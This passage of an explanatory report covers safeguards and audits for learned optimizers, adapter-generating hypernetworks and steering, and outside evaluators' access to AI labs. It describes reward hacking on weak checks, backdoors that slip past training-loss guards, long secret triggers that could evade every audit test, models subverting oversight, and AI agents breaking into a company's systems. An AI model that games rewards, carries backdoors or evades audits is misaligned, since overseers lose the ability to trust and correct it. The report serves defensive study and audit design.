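Some safeguards work while the controller is running. For learned optimizers, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, compare each proposal with one from a hand-written rule. If the learned optimizer proposes weights yₖ and the hand-written rule proposes zₖ, the guard chooses:

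θₖ₊₁ = yₖ if F(yₖ) < F(zₖ), and zₖ otherwise

Here F is the target's loss. With a small enough step size, gradient descent lowers a smooth loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. The guard accepts the learned proposal only when it lowers the loss more than gradient descent would, so the loss always falls by at least that multiple. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the weights converge to that minimum whatever the learned optimizer proposes. For other losses, Vítků and colleagues claim only convergence to a local minimum.

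In the experiments, the learned optimizer and the hand-written rule each took ten steps from the same weights, and the guard compared the results on ten fresh batches of data. The learned optimizer began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, even on the task it had been trained on. The guard then switched to the hand-written rule, and the loss kept falling. The learned optimizer had not been trained on convolutional networks, and it diverged very quickly on them. The guarded version did about as well on these networks as the hand-written rule alone.

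The guarantee assumes that the guard knows the exact loss. On one simple dataset, the guarded version started to diverge after 20,000 steps, apparently because ten batches were too few to show which proposal was better. If the true difference in loss were 0.001 and the measured difference varied between batches with a standard deviation of 0.01, the guard would choose wrongly 38% of the time with ten batches and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. Longer comparisons with more batches fixed the problem in follow-up experiments.

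The guard can also reject good proposals. In the earlier example of short-horizon bias, a step size of 0.5 gives a lower loss than 0.01 after 100 steps, but a higher loss after ten (0.619 versus 0.499). A guard that compared them every ten steps would always choose the smaller step, and training would make almost no progress.

Because the guard looks only at training loss, it would also accept updates that planted a backdoor in the target while lowering that loss.

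A simpler safeguard is to keep the optimizer within the conditions it was trained for. Metz and colleagues released a version of VeLO that automatically keeps the number of updates below 150,000. In a run of 500,000 batches, for example, it can average the gradients of four batches before each update, reducing the number of updates to 125,000.

### Spending strong checks where cheating pays most

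During reinforcement learning, developers can usually run a weak check on every answer but a strong check on only some. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out which answers should get the strong check. In the paper, the weak check was a test the target could cheat, and the strong check was a more reliable test of whether the answer was correct.

The target writes K answers to each problem. An answer that passes the weak check gets a reward of a, and one that fails gets b. The training algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

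Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If k of the K answers pass and the rest get b, each passing answer has an advantage of √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)), whether or not it cheated. For K = 16:

| Answers that pass | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each | 3.75 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0 |

A cheating answer therefore gets the strongest push when it is the only one in its group to pass. Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a fixed share of all passing answers.

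They give each cheating answer they catch a reward of 2b − a. In their LeetCode programming tests, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so the penalty was −2.5. Suppose a group contains four cheating answers and 12 failures. If the cheating answers got 0.5 like the failures, every advantage would be zero and the target would learn nothing from the group. With −2.5, training pushes the target away from cheating as strongly as it would have pushed toward cheating if the cheating had not been caught.

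The researchers started from a model that cheated in 24% of its answers and strongly checked about a third of the passing ones:

| Answers checked | Cheating in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Individual answers at random | 46–56% |
| None | 53% |

The first method used about half as many strong checks as either random method, because fewer answers passed once cheating declined. The penalty was essential, since checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46% when cheating answers received 0.5 instead. Checking 20% of passing answers was enough, but checking 10% left cheating at 40% to 45%.

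These results come from small models, short training runs and strong checks that the researchers treated as reliable. An answer that wrongly passes both checks keeps its reward, and training would push the target toward more answers like it. Cheating that is already widespread is also harder to catch, because more of it is in groups where most answers pass, and this method checks those groups last.

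An auditor can't estimate how common cheating is from the share of targeted checks that find it. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found cheating, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers checked groups in random order. A separate random sample would give a better estimate.

Reward models give continuous scores, so developers would have to decide what counts as passing before using this method. They could also try the method on a hypernetwork trained on a judge's score, treating several edits for the same request as a group.

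### Limiting what an edit can do

A limit works even when nobody has detected a fault. The simplest is a size cap, which shortens any edit u with a norm above B:

u ← u · min(1, B / ‖u‖)

For an adapter, this cap limits the change in a layer's output for activation h to B‖h‖. It also blocks strong edits that users want, such as the amplified adapters that Cheng and colleagues used to override well-established facts.

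Small harmful edits would still get through, and edits within the cap can add up. If n adapters each have norm B and an average cosine of c, their sum has norm B√(n + n(n − 1)c). With the average cosines measured earlier, the sum of eight adapters has norm 4.0B for Doc-to-LoRA and 7.6B for SHINE, so the system should apply the cap to the sum. For a learned optimizer, a cap on each update does little to limit the total change over thousands of steps.

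Another limit keeps activations within their usual range. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, start with activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behavior. They choose the largest steering strength α that satisfies

d(h + αv) ≤ ε

where v is the steering vector and d measures distance from the average example, relative to how much the examples vary in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples fall. In one dimension, if the examples follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, ε is 1.96. An activation of 1 then gets a push of 5.96, and an activation of 6 gets only 0.96.

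On five of six language models, this method had the highest average steering score of those compared. The tests used steering vectors computed from averages, not ones from a hypernetwork. If no strength brings the activation into range, the method uses the strength that comes closest, so it doesn't strictly enforce the limit. It also measures distance after discarding some directions of variation, so a faulty hypernetwork could push the activation along those directions undetected. Even an activation within range can be wrong for the request, since both refusing and complying are ordinary behavior for a chatbot.

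The strictest limit lets the controller choose only from edits that someone has already tested. For the system with eight safety policies, developers could generate all 256 adapters in advance and test each on 3,000 prompts, a total of 768,000 answers. The controller could still pick the wrong adapter, and a trigger in the request could make it pick the one with every policy off, though a hand-written rule could exclude that adapter. A backdoor in one of the adapters could also survive the tests. This approach doesn't suit Doc-to-LoRA, which has to handle new documents.

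Nobody seems to have tested size caps or lists of approved edits as safeguards against a faulty hypernetwork.

### What outside assessors examine today

Outside assessors have often had limited access. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly by running 38 difficult software tasks through its programming interface. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved.

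Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff would get employee-like access and publish their risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

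OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two have published detailed scopes:

- **Apollo Research.** According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert oversight. One question is whether training encourages this, which could involve examining the reward signal.
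- **Transluce.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Staff can read many transcripts from earlier training runs, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the program is much weaker than OpenAI promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

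None of these published scopes lists reward models, learned optimizers or hypernetworks as systems to audit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends what such assessments should cover, doesn't list them among its three priority areas either. Guard classifiers may be partly covered, since OpenAI's announcement mentions safeguards and monitoring systems. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also describes the model's guards, but it is the developer's own account.

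### An audit plan for an invented hypernetwork

Suppose a company builds a hypernetwork that reads a customer's written safety policy and generates an adapter for the company's chatbot. The developers first train the hypernetwork so that the chatbot with the adapter gives the same answers as the original chatbot with the policy in its prompt. They then fine-tune the hypernetwork on a judge's score. They give the auditor the hypernetwork's weights, training data and saved versions, a log of 50,000 trial edits, and three clean controls.

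The thresholds below are also invented. In a real audit, the company and the auditor should agree on them before testing starts.

| Test | Fault it can reveal | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audit of 30 copies with planted faults and 30 clean ones | An audit too weak to trust | The auditors find fewer than 27 faults or flag more than 3 clean copies |
| Policies from new customers, with harmful prompts | Misgeneralization | Unsafe answers are over 2 points more common than with the policy in the prompt |
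| Rewording a policy, then reversing one clause | A hypernetwork that recognizes policies without following their content | Over 2% of rewordings change the chatbot's behavior, or over 5% of reversals don't |
| Every pair of common policies | One policy weakening another | Any pair raises unsafe answers by over 5 points |
| Harmless and unrelated questions | Unnecessary refusals or lost knowledge | Refusals rise by over 1 point or accuracy falls by over 2 |
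| Adding each of 24,000 tokens to policies and user messages | A backdoor with a short trigger | Any token raises unsafe answers by 20 points on fresh prompts |
| Applying the average of 1,000 adapters | A fault added to every adapter | Unsafe answers are over 2 points more common than with any clean control's average adapter |
| Choosing the best of 64 edits by the judge's score | Reward hacking | Expert ratings fall as the judge's score rises |

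The blind audit comes first because the other results mean little if the auditors miss most planted faults. Finding 27 of 30 is 90% recall, although the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 98%.

The test of new policies should use many policies with a few prompts each, because every policy produces a different adapter. If answers under the same policy have a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 answers spread over 30 policies provide only as much information as 144 independent answers. The same number spread over 1,000 policies provides as much information as about 2,140.

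Running many different tests raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeating one audit does. If each of the eight tests independently has a 5% chance of failing a sound controller, such a controller will fail at least one of them 34% of the time. Requiring the same test to fail again on fresh inputs lowers this to 2%, but a test that catches a real fault 90% of the time would then catch it only 81% of the time. The auditor might therefore repeat only the tests that the controller fails narrowly.

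Once the auditor confirms a failure, a swap test with a clean control can show whether the hypernetwork or the chatbot caused it. After the developers fix the problem, the auditor should retest with new policies and prompts, since the developers may have tuned the fix to the old ones.

Even if the hypernetwork passes, the company still needs safeguards, because a trigger that depends on a long secret key could get past every test in the table. The system could reject any adapter with a norm above the highest seen in the clean controls and put the policy in the chatbot's prompt instead. In the earlier study of safety adapters, this kind of prompting was slightly less safe than the adapter, so the fallback would reduce safety somewhat, but the chatbot would still have a policy. The auditor could use the log to test new kinds of policies as customers begin to submit them.
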